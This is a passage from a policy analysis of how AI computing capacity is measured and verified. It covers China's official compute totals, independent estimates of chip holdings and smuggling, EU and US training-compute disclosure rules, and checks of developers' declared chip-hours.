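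Numerical precision may explain the gap, because CAICT's white papers convert intelligent computing to FP32 and the newer totals are in FP16. An AI chip's FP16 speed can be far more than double its FP32 speed, whereas doubling alone would raise 90 EFLOPS only to 180, far too little to close the gap. The usual doubling applies to the special matrix units inside AI chips, but ordinary FP32 arithmetic runs on slower, general-purpose units. An H100 performs about 67 trillion FP32 operations a second and 989 trillion at FP16, a ratio of nearly 15. The speeds are 19.5 and 312 trillion for the older A100, and 44 and 148 trillion for the H20.

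Applying those speeds to ChinaTalk's estimates of the Nvidia chips that China bought or smuggled gives a rough test:

| Chips | Number | EFLOPS at FP16 | EFLOPS at ordinary FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 318,866 | 99.5 | 6.2 |
| H800 | 116,423 | 115.1 | 7.8 |
| H20 | 1,495,352 | 221.3 | 65.8 |
| Smuggled in 2024, treated as H100s | 140,000 | 138.5 | 9.4 |
| Total | | 574.4 | 89.2 |

(The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made for China.)

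The FP32 total almost exactly matches MIIT's figure of 90, but this is partly luck, because the tally includes H20s that Chinese companies bought in early 2025 and leaves out Huawei's chips. The ratio between the columns is more informative. Changing only the precision multiplies this fleet's capacity by 6.4, which could account for most of the eightfold jump.

Wider coverage may explain some of the rest. The first figure in the new series is for the end of March 2025, the date of the three agencies' stocktake. The old total of 280 EFLOPS also looks like a count of infrastructure rather than shipments. CAICT's shipment total was 202 EFLOPS in 2021, after growing 50 per cent that year, so it should have passed 280 well before the end of 2024. MIIT could resolve the question by publishing totals under both definitions for the same date.

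The change in definition led to some strange percentages in the press. People's Posts and Telecommunications News described the 748 EFLOPS as 35 per cent of China's computing power, which would make the total 2,137 EFLOPS. The 35 per cent is probably a share from the old definition, applied to the new number. A government plan translated by CSET set a 2025 goal of more than 300 EFLOPS, with intelligent computing making up 35 per cent.

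Adding the 748 EFLOPS to the 190 EFLOPS of non-intelligent computing at the end of 2024 gives an intelligent share of 80 per cent instead. A more recent total gives a similar share. The head of the National Data Administration put all computing at over 3.1 million PFLOPS (3,100 EFLOPS), according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*, and 2,592 EFLOPS would be about 84 per cent of that. These shares are hard to interpret because officials may still measure ordinary servers at FP32. If so, they are adding figures measured at different precisions, which makes the intelligent share look larger than it would at a common precision.

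Regional figures have a similar break. The National Data Administration reported that China's eight national computing hubs had 215.5 EFLOPS in early 2025, 80.8 per cent of it intelligent. That is 174 EFLOPS of intelligent compute, or 23 per cent of the national total. A year later CGTN reported that the hubs held more than 80 per cent of the national 1,880 EFLOPS, or more than 1,504. Hub capacity would have had to grow more than eightfold while the national total grew two and a half times. Officials may have first counted only the designated data-centre clusters and later the whole surrounding regions. Anyone using these figures to track where China is building should check whether the boundaries changed.

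### Comparison with an independent count

The end-2025 total of 1,590 EFLOPS converts to 1.61 million H100e. ChinaTalk's estimate of the chips inside China has three parts:

| Component | H100e | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Total | 1,816,000 | |

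ChinaTalk's total is 13 per cent above the official figure. ChinaTalk uses 8-bit speeds and the official figure uses FP16, but most of these chips have about the same H100e value at either precision. The two counts also seem independent, because ChinaTalk built its estimate from sales data, company reports and a simulation of smuggling, and the official figure came up only in a reader's comment on the finished article.

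The 13 per cent gap makes it unlikely that either total is wrong by a factor of three or four, but it is much weaker evidence about the components. If smugglers had brought in 652,000 H100e and Chinese designers had supplied only 704,000, ChinaTalk's total would be the same, and both numbers would fall within its ranges. Yet American officials would conclude that enforcement was failing more badly than they had thought and that Huawei and its Chinese rivals were weaker.

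Other estimates show that errors of this size are realistic. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100e. If we use that instead of ChinaTalk's figure, the total inside China rises to 2.02 million H100e, and the official count is 21 per cent below that total.

It's also unclear whether the official total includes smuggled chips. If their owners didn't report them, the official figure should be compared with ChinaTalk's other two components, which total 1.36 million H100e, and it is 18 per cent too high instead of 11 per cent too low. Inflated reporting could easily produce this excess. If operators reported a quarter of the 1,590 EFLOPS at sparse speeds, which are twice the dense speeds, the true dense capacity would be about 1,391 EFLOPS, or 1.41 million H100e.

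ChinaTalk's total should be somewhat higher than the official one, because it counts all the chips that China acquired, including any that have since burned out, while the official figure is supposed to count capacity in place. But ChinaTalk's figures for several smaller Chinese chip designers stop in mid-2025, which lowers its total. Nobody outside the Chinese government can work out how far these differences offset each other.

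Neither number covers the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Even an accurate count of every chip in China would leave out more than a third of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese developers can use.

IDC's figures offer less independent support for MIIT's than they seem to. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* relays a forecast by IDC and Inspur of 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, which implies about 1,371 for 2025. MIIT's figure for 2025 was 16 per cent higher, at 1,590, and MIIT's total had already passed the 2026 forecast by September. IDC's first forecast for 2025 was lower still, at 1,037 EFLOPS. The two series follow the same trend, but CAICT's white papers list IDC among the sources for their estimates, so some of the agreement may come from shared data.

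### Whether chip supply can explain the growth in 2026

Between the end of 2025 and the end of September 2026 the official total rose by 1,002 EFLOPS, or 1.01 million H100e. China must have obtained the chips from somewhere. A simple estimate assumes that the main sources carried on as before:

| Source, January to September 2026 | Assumption | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, at the same monthly rate | 398,000 |
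| Other Chinese designers | As much in nine months as ChinaTalk counts for all earlier years | 203,000 |
| Smuggling | ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025, at the same monthly rate | 234,000 |
| Total | | 835,000 |

This leaves about 178,000 H100e unexplained, even with a generous assumption for the smaller designers. Installation delays could explain the gap. ChinaTalk's count for the end of 2025 exceeds the official one by about 208,000, and some of those chips may not have been installed yet because their data centres weren't ready. Legal imports could also explain it. Exame reports that Washington allowed limited chip sales to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and that Beijing let the AI developer DeepSeek buy H200s. Nvidia had made no sales under its H200 licences by April 2026, but sales of 178,000 H200s in the following months would close the gap.

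Huawei may also have increased production. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, considers a case in which Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026. If each matched the Ascend 910C, at about 0.77 H100e, nine months of production would supply 1.15 million H100e and explain all the growth. But CFR calls these assumptions "very aggressive". Epoch AI also expects shortages of high-bandwidth memory to hold Huawei back, and estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026.

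The reported growth is possible without a large hidden source of chips, but only if buyers install chips quickly and report almost all of them, including smuggled ones.

The rise in the second half of 2025 is harder to explain. Official capacity grew by 802 EFLOPS, or 811,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei and ChinaTalk's for smuggling total 842,000 H100e for the whole of 2025, and the United States had restricted the H20 by July. Either chips bought earlier account for much of the rise, or operators began reporting sites they had previously left out. A national statistic can rise because of more complete reporting as well as new hardware, which would complicate any treaty that limited growth from a declared baseline.

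### Estimating China's compute from demand

A second analyst at ChinaTalk tried to work out how many chips China needs for the AI services it runs. He and the author of the supply estimate did not exchange results until both had finished. The calculation goes:

1. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other services need about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. Chips in service are busy 55 per cent of the time, so these services need 237,000 ÷ 0.55, or about 431,000 H100e.
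3. Training needs 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months at 80 per cent utilisation, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, which implies 128,000 H100e.
4. The two together make about 558,000 H100e. Only 20 per cent of the whole fleet is in use at any moment, so the total is 558,000 ÷ 0.20, or 2.8 million.

The result matches the supply estimate that includes remote access, but the match depends on the 20 per cent figure, which comes mostly from conversations. Dividing by it in the last step multiplies the total by five. Using 10 per cent instead would give 5.6 million, and 30 per cent would give 1.9 million.

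The last step also appears to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20 per cent as the share of all purchased chips that are doing anything at a given moment, but step 2 already adds chips to cover idle periods. Without that addition, the services need 237,000 H100e and training needs an average of 34,000 (298 million H100e-hours ÷ 8,760 hours). Dividing the total of 271,000 by 0.20 gives 1.36 million, about half the published figure. The 20 per cent could instead mean the share of chips in service at all. The arithmetic would then be right, but four-fifths of China's chips would be in transit, in reserve or otherwise out of service.

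Some of the inputs are also weak. The largest category of services, model access for business customers, accounts for 50,000 H100e. ChinaTalk derives that figure from American usage and a judgement that Chinese demand is about 40 per cent as large. Another 45,000 covers surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems, and the author is least confident in that number. The estimate usefully suggests that China's AI services could run on a fraction of its chips, but it can't confirm a total to within a factor of two.

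Official sources support the idea that a good deal of capacity is idle. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) found that the load on AI computing centres varied widely, and singled out centres led by local governments or state-owned companies. MIIT's rack utilisation rate of 71.4 per cent is consistent with this, because it covers all kinds of computing facilities and a rack can be full of equipment that nobody is using.

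### The claim of compute "6,000 times" higher

*China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a South China Morning Post article reprinted in The Star, compares MIIT's figure of 1,882 EFLOPS with the capacity of China's machines on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Dividing 1,882 by 6,000 gives about 0.3 EFLOPS for the listed Chinese machines. The article calls the difference a possible "dark pool" of compute, although China's government announced the 1,882 EFLOPS figure at a press conference.

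The article itself concedes that the figures are not directly comparable. They differ in at least three ways:

- **Precision.** The Top500 uses 64-bit arithmetic and MIIT uses 16-bit. The article estimates that 1,882 EFLOPS would shrink to between 120 and 230 on the Top500's standard.
- **Peak and measured speed.** Machines on the Top500 have to solve a large set of equations, and the list records how fast they did it. China's national total appears to add up theoretical peak speeds.
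- **Coverage.** The Top500 lists individual supercomputers whose owners choose to submit results. MIIT counts AI capacity across the country, most of which nobody would enter in such a contest.

Adjusting for precision reduces the ratio from 6,000 to between 380 and 730. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in what the two sources cover. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500 list, said in 2023 that China had stopped submitting details of its most advanced machines, so the list does omit some supercomputers. But China's statistics count supercomputing separately from intelligent computing, so the 1,882 EFLOPS figure may exclude those machines too.

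The same comparison would make American compute look hidden too. El Capitan, the fastest American machine on the list, reaches about 1.8 EFLOPS. The six buildings that Oracle had delivered in Abilene by September 2026 have a combined peak of about 754 EFLOPS at FP16, more than 400 times as much. These buildings are not hidden, since Oracle described them to its investors.

### What other governments publish

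The United States has no equivalent of China's national compute total. The Star attributes this to private ownership of most of the infrastructure and to differing standards of measurement. Federal surveys of data centres and the European Union's reporting scheme cover energy rather than compute. The EU publishes the specifications of the supercomputers it funds jointly with member states, and Britain's government does the same for public research machines such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Neither set of disclosures includes the much larger private fleets.

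India comes closer to counting privately owned chips. Its government publishes the number of GPUs, in the tens of thousands, that cloud companies have agreed to rent out through a subsidised national scheme. This figure excludes GPUs that the same companies hold outside the scheme and those that other companies own.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has tried to compare countries by counting "cloud regions", the groups of data centres from which large cloud companies sell computing. It also notes which regions offer AI chips. The count covers private infrastructure, and most of the data comes from the companies' own websites. But because it counts regions instead of chips, a company could add 100,000 GPUs to an existing region without changing the host country's total.

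## Developers' reports of training compute

National totals are counts of chips, but enforcing a law or treaty that limits AI models also requires knowing how much computation was used to train each model. Only the developer has complete records of this. Outsiders can calculate it in two ways if the developer publishes a few basic facts.

### Two methods of calculation

The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in its guidelines for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. One starts from the hardware:

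training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve on average. The other method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

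DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, is now an old model, but its published inputs are unusually complete. It has 671 billion parameters and uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture of experts. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, counts only these active parameters when it estimates the compute of such models. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, gives the amount of training text as 14.8 trillion tokens:

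6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.29 × 10^24 operations

Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give 5.96 × 10^25 operations, 18 times as many as counting only the parameters used for each token. The European Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters, but it applies only to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A developer who missed that restriction would put DeepSeek-V3 far above the EU's main threshold of 10^25 operations instead of well below it.

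For the hardware method, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 180,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chip per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million chip-hours for 14.8 trillion. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so at full speed those hours would supply:

2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 9.48 × 10^24 operations

Setting the two results equal implies a utilisation of 3.29 ÷ 9.48, or about 35 per cent. The reported length of the run is also consistent. *LLMs4All* (2025), another survey, reports that DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for 55 days, or 2.70 million chip-hours.

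All these inputs come from DeepSeek, so the agreement shows only that its figures are consistent with one another. The test is also loose. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for this kind of training on H800s. If DeepSeek had used twice as many chip-hours as it reported, its utilisation would have been 17 per cent, which is within that range. If it had reported half as many chip-hours as it did, the implied utilisation of 69 per cent would have looked suspicious.

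Utilisation is also easy to misstate. DeepSeek trained partly at 8-bit precision, where the chip's peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so the same run achieved about 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so either peak gives the same total if the utilisation figure is based on that peak. Monitoring software often reports "GPU utilisation" as the share of time a chip is doing anything at all. If a developer entered a 95 per cent reading of that kind into the hardware formula, it would overstate DeepSeek-V3's compute almost threefold.

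One of the Commission's own examples shows how much the methods can differ. For an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 370,000 hours of H100 time, the Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The details match Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. *UberWeb* applies the token formula to that model, with 9 trillion tokens, and gets 5.4 × 10^22, about a twelfth as much. The two estimates would agree if utilisation were about 4 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because Meta trained the model to imitate the outputs of larger ones, and the token formula does not count the computation needed to run them. The estimates fall on opposite sides of 10^23, the level at which the EU begins to treat a model as general-purpose.

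### What the total leaves out

Even a perfect calculation covers only the work that somebody has decided to count. The Commission's general rule for the 10^25 threshold is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it allows several exceptions:

| Work | Counts towards the EU threshold? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that change the model's parameters | Yes |
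| Generating synthetic training data that stays private, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Exploratory experiments, and synthetic-data projects that fail | No |
| Evaluating the model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave | No |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one | No |
| Training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
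| Answering users' requests (inference) | No |

The guidelines don't cover a main training run that fails and has to start again. Under the general rule, the wasted compute would probably not count toward the total, since it adds nothing to the finished model.

The excluded work can use much more compute than the run itself. Denain and Wu compared spending on the final training runs of released models with total compute spending on research and development (R&D). They had already estimated OpenAI's figures, and MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

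| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |

The companies' disclosures support the totals much better than the final runs' shares of them. Denain and Wu had to work out the cost of each final run from estimated operations, utilisation and rental prices. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one family of video models, and excluding that family lowers it to about 12 per cent, with a range of 6 to 24. Z.ai's total covers only computing services it bought from others, so counting any R&D on its own machines would lower its share. All three figures are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably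 account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, makes the conversion between operations and chip-hours even less certain. For much of the time the model is generating attempts, which uses little of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Denain and Wu put utilisation during reinforcement learning at 5 to 20 per cent in the body of their article and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. At 5 per cent, each operation would take about seven times as much chip time as it did in DeepSeek-V3's main run.

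### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 took a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day. Much of the commentary treated $5.6 million as the price of competing with the leading American developers.

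There is little reason to think DeepSeek's figure was false. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that DeepSeek's paper openly excluded the many earlier experiments. CSIS says the paper also excluded post-training, but that seems to be a mistake, because DeepSeek attributes 2.664 million GPU hours to the main run and the other 124,000 to post-training and a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts.

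DeepSeek's figure covers only V3, and the company had many more chips than it used to train that model. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips: 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. The V3 training run used 2,048 chips for less than two months. Those would be 4 per cent of the fleet by number but 8 per cent by computing power, because the H20s are much weaker and the whole fleet is equivalent to only about 24,500 H100e. Over a full year, the fleet could supply about 215 million H100e-hours, or 77 times what DeepSeek reported for V3.

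SemiAnalysis also estimated that the two companies had spent $1.63 billion on servers, and critics compared this with the $5.6 million. That comparison is also misleading, because it sets the purchase price of a whole fleet against two months' rent on a small part of it. If the $1.63 billion includes the 10,000 older A100s that SemiAnalysis counted, the average is about $27,000 a chip. At that price, buying the 2,048 chips would have cost about $56 million, ten times the rent. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, argued that the compute of a final run is useful for judging efficiency but a poor guide to a model's actual cost.

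The dispute also matters for export controls. Nvidia could never legally sell the H100 in China, so a company that used H100s there would have good reason not to say so. The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of DeepSeek's technical improvements suit chips with slow links between them, such as the H800. This is good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, but it can't show which other chips the company had. An official who had only the technical paper would know about the 2,048 chips it reports but not about the other 48,000 or so.

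### What developers disclose

Few developers now publish as much as DeepSeek did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their leading models. Nine questions concerned compute, including how much went into the final run and the whole project, and what hardware was used.

| Companies | Compute score |
|---|---|
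| IBM, Writer | 100 per cent |
| DeepSeek | 44 per cent |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 22 per cent |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 11 per cent |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0 per cent |

IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed both the compute of the final run and the total including R&D. No other company disclosed either figure. Wan and colleagues note that developers were most secretive about the models that probably used the most compute. Some developers had also become less open. AI21 Labs gave a figure of 6 × 10^23 operations in 2024 but none in 2025, and Meta didn't publish a technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

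Outsiders can sometimes calculate a developer's training compute despite its low score. Alibaba scored 11 per cent on compute, but it publishes the size of its Qwen3 models and the amount of text used to train them. *UberWeb* used these figures to calculate that training the 8-billion-parameter version took about 1.7 × 10^24 operations.

Neither formula can be applied to the largest American models, because their developers don't publish the necessary inputs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The report's figures for training compute come from Epoch AI, which estimates what developers don't report. When Epoch AI can't use either formula, it may estimate a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models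 whose compute it knows. This method is reasonable for charting a trend but almost useless for checking a declaration, because a developer with better methods can get the same scores from less compute.

Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if it should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "Likely" if within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" if within a factor of 30. Even with a "Confident" estimate of 10^25 operations, the true value could be anywhere from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25.

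### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on how to calculate training compute. Its duties increase at two levels:

- **Above 10^23 operations**, a model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, generally counts as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its provider must keep technical documentation, including the compute used in training, and give it to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) or to national authorities on request.
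- **Above 10^25 operations**, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that this can happen before training begins, because developers reserve the chips for a large run well in advance.

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak would need about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. That is equivalent to running 3,250 chips for 90 days, so the higher threshold roughly matches the smallest projects that Baker and colleagues want a treaty to detect.

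Providers may use any method of calculation that, in their best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30 per cent, and they must document their assumptions. A company that reported 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still be within the permitted error. Outsiders' estimates, which have a threefold margin of error, are too imprecise for enforcing a 30 per cent limit. The AI Office has a better chance of enforcing it because it can demand information and carry out its own evaluations. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

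The public sees much less. Providers have to publish a summary of the content they trained on, but the compute figure goes to regulators, who must protect trade secrets. Some figures may never reach a regulator at all:

- Open-source models below 10^25 operations don't need the technical documentation. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24, would qualify if its licence met the Commission's conditions.
- Models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.
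- A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. For DeepSeek-V3 that would be about 1.1 × 10^24 operations.

American law requires less disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach with the same threshold. Both laws use training compute to decide who is covered, but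 neither makes developers publish the total, so the required disclosures would not distinguish a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations from one trained with 10^27. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected that 10 models would be above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

In 2024, the federal government proposed its own reporting rule, which would have covered computing clusters as well as training runs. The EU and state duties apply to models, so a verifier would need more information to find out how a developer had used all of its chips.

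### Comparing training runs with chip-hours

If a developer declared both its chips and its training runs, a verifier could check one against the other. Rearranging the hardware formula gives the chip time that a run should have taken:

chip-hours = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Suppose a developer declares 10,000 H100s, which have 21.6 million hours available in 90 days, and one training run of 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The verifier doesn't know the utilisation:

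| Utilisation of the declared run | Hours it needed | Hours left over | What the leftover hours could train at 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 14.0 million | 7.6 million | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 40 per cent | 10.5 million | 11.1 million | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 50 per cent | 8.4 million | 13.2 million | 1.9 × 10^25 |

The test works well when a declared run needs more chip-hours than the declared chips could supply. If the declared run had needed 30 million chip-hours, the developer would have had to use undeclared chips, because 10,000 chips can supply at most 21.6 million in that time. But a developer that cheats is more likely to omit a run than to declare one too large for its chips, and the verifier would then see only a surplus of chip-hours. In every row of the table, that surplus is large enough to train a secret second model above the EU threshold.

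An honest developer would have a surplus too, because its chips also serve users, run experiments, repeat failed jobs and sit idle while engineers fix bugs. Inference leaves customer records that a verifier might be able to examine, and experiments leave some code and results, but idle time leaves almost no evidence. A developer could account for 5.4 million chip-hours by saying that its chips had been idle for a quarter of the 90 days. That is enough to train a model with more than twice the compute of DeepSeek-V3. If the rules didn't require developers to report idle time, it could leave those hours out of its report.

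A training run can leave much of a cluster free for other work. Meta built a cluster of about 24,000 H100s and used at most 16,000 of them to train its largest Llama 3 model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The other 8,000 could supply 17 million chip-hours in 90 days, six times the total used to train DeepSeek-V3. Meta had good reason to use them for something else, but a declaration covering only the training run wouldn't show what they were used for.

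The surplus is larger still for a whole company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about equally between R&D and inference. If final training runs still took about a tenth of R&D compute, as in 2024, they would account for only 5 per cent of OpenAI's chip-hours. One per cent of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, or about 17,400 H100e, could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in a year at 40 per cent utilisation, twice the threshold in the California and New York laws. To rule out a hidden run of that size, a verifier would have to know how more than 99 per cent of OpenAI's chip time was used.

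Epoch AI found that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading developers, so declarations from those developers alone wouldn't be enough. Cloud companies would also have to declare their chip-hours, and the verifier would have to check each customer's reported use against its supplier's declaration.

Developers and cloud companies could make their compute reports easier to check by reporting idle time for each cluster and each day. A chip waiting for work draws far less power than one training a model, so a verifier could compare the reported idle hours with electricity readings from the same days. A single idle-time figure for a whole quarter would be much harder to check.

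## Chips and cloud access that official records miss

Checks of chip-hours only work on declared chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers can use 2.8 million H100e. More than half of that total falls into two groups that sales figures and customs returns don't identify: about 452,000 H100e smuggled into China and about 1.03 million that Chinese firms rent abroad. Nvidia's accounts include most of these chips because nearly all began as ordinary sales, but the accounts don't show who later moved a chip to another country or who pays to use it.

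*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two main smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies outside China buy small batches of chips from resellers and re-export them. In the second, a real cloud company buys large batches directly from server makers and sends some of the chips on. False paperwork and misdescribed goods hide the last step, so an exporter's records can be accurate up to the first delivery but not show where the chips go afterward.

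### Scaling up from known cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggled total in two ways. One starts from chips that allegedly left the lawful supply chain, and the other from dealers who sell restricted chips inside China. For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI lists the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described for 2024 and 2025:

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
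| Supermicro, a server maker | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed, a cloud company | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Two cases account for 89 per cent of the computing power, and no court has established the number of chips in either.

The list needs two corrections, which pull in opposite directions. Some of the alleged chips never reached China, and some smuggling never came to light:

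smuggled total = alleged chips × share that arrived ÷ share of smuggling detected

For the share that arrived, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips. It also takes off about 20 per cent for inaccurate reporting. With the middle value for each, the alleged 282,000 H100e shrinks to:

0.8 × (106,000 + 55,500 + 30,000) ≈ 153,000 H100e

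The share detected has a much larger effect. Epoch AI's median is about 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if all 282,000 H100e arrived | Total if 153,000 H100e arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.82 million | 1.53 million |
| 25 per cent | 1.13 million | 612,000 |
| 80 per cent | 353,000 | 191,000 |

The right-hand column comes close to Epoch AI's own result. Its simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every input, gives a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. (One of its notes puts the top of the detection range at 60 per cent instead of 80, which would raise the lowest figure in the table from 191,000 to 255,000.)

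Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its median estimate partly on estimates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. This is a reasonable argument against choosing 2 per cent, but it doesn't show whether the rate is 15 or 50 per cent.

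A 25 per cent detection rate implies that about 459,000 H100e reached China undetected, three times the 153,000 from the known cases. That is equivalent to three more schemes like Supermicro's, three more like Megaspeed's and thirty more like the smaller ones, with the same allowance for chips that never arrived. Large schemes may be easier to spot because they buy from only a few suppliers. If investigators caught half of the large schemes and a tenth of the small ones, the total would be about 500,000 H100e. Using different rates for large and small schemes can therefore give a similar answer, but the calculation still depends on guesses about undetected cases.

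### Counting dealers in China

The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each one sells in a year, then allows for buyers who don't use dealers. For 2024 Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers selling 204 to 12,000 chips each, and that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through them. The middle values, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips:

75 × 1,560 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

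Before the adjustment for direct buyers, multiplying the two low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million. Neither extreme is likely, but the gap between them shows how uncertain the estimate is. The evidence comes mostly from journalists. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them, and a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. A shop may advertise chips it doesn't have, and several shops may offer the same batch. There was less reporting on dealer numbers in 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range for that year to between 20 and 200.

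The best evidence on volume in 2025 is a Financial Times report that dealers sold over $1 billion of restricted chips between April and July. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. At that rate, a full year of sales would total about 176,000 H100e. Epoch AI's final estimate for 2025 is 480,000 H100e, so most of the estimate consists of sales that no reporter documented.

The resale-side estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two sides, giving more weight to the diversion side, and gets a combined median of 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

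That median is above 615,000, the midpoint of 530,000 and 700,000, because averaging draws raises the median when very high values are possible. For example, suppose two independent estimates can each be 1, 2 or 9 with equal probability. Each has a median of 2, but their average has a median of 5, because a single 9 makes the average at least 5.

Averaging also narrows the interval. The combined low end of 290,000 is higher than the low end of either estimate, because a very low draw from one is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the two estimates' errors are independent, but the estimates share some evidence. Five cases appear in both lists, and some of the chips in the Financial Times report may be the same ones as in the Supermicro servers. The true interval is therefore probably wider than the published one, particularly at the low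 end.

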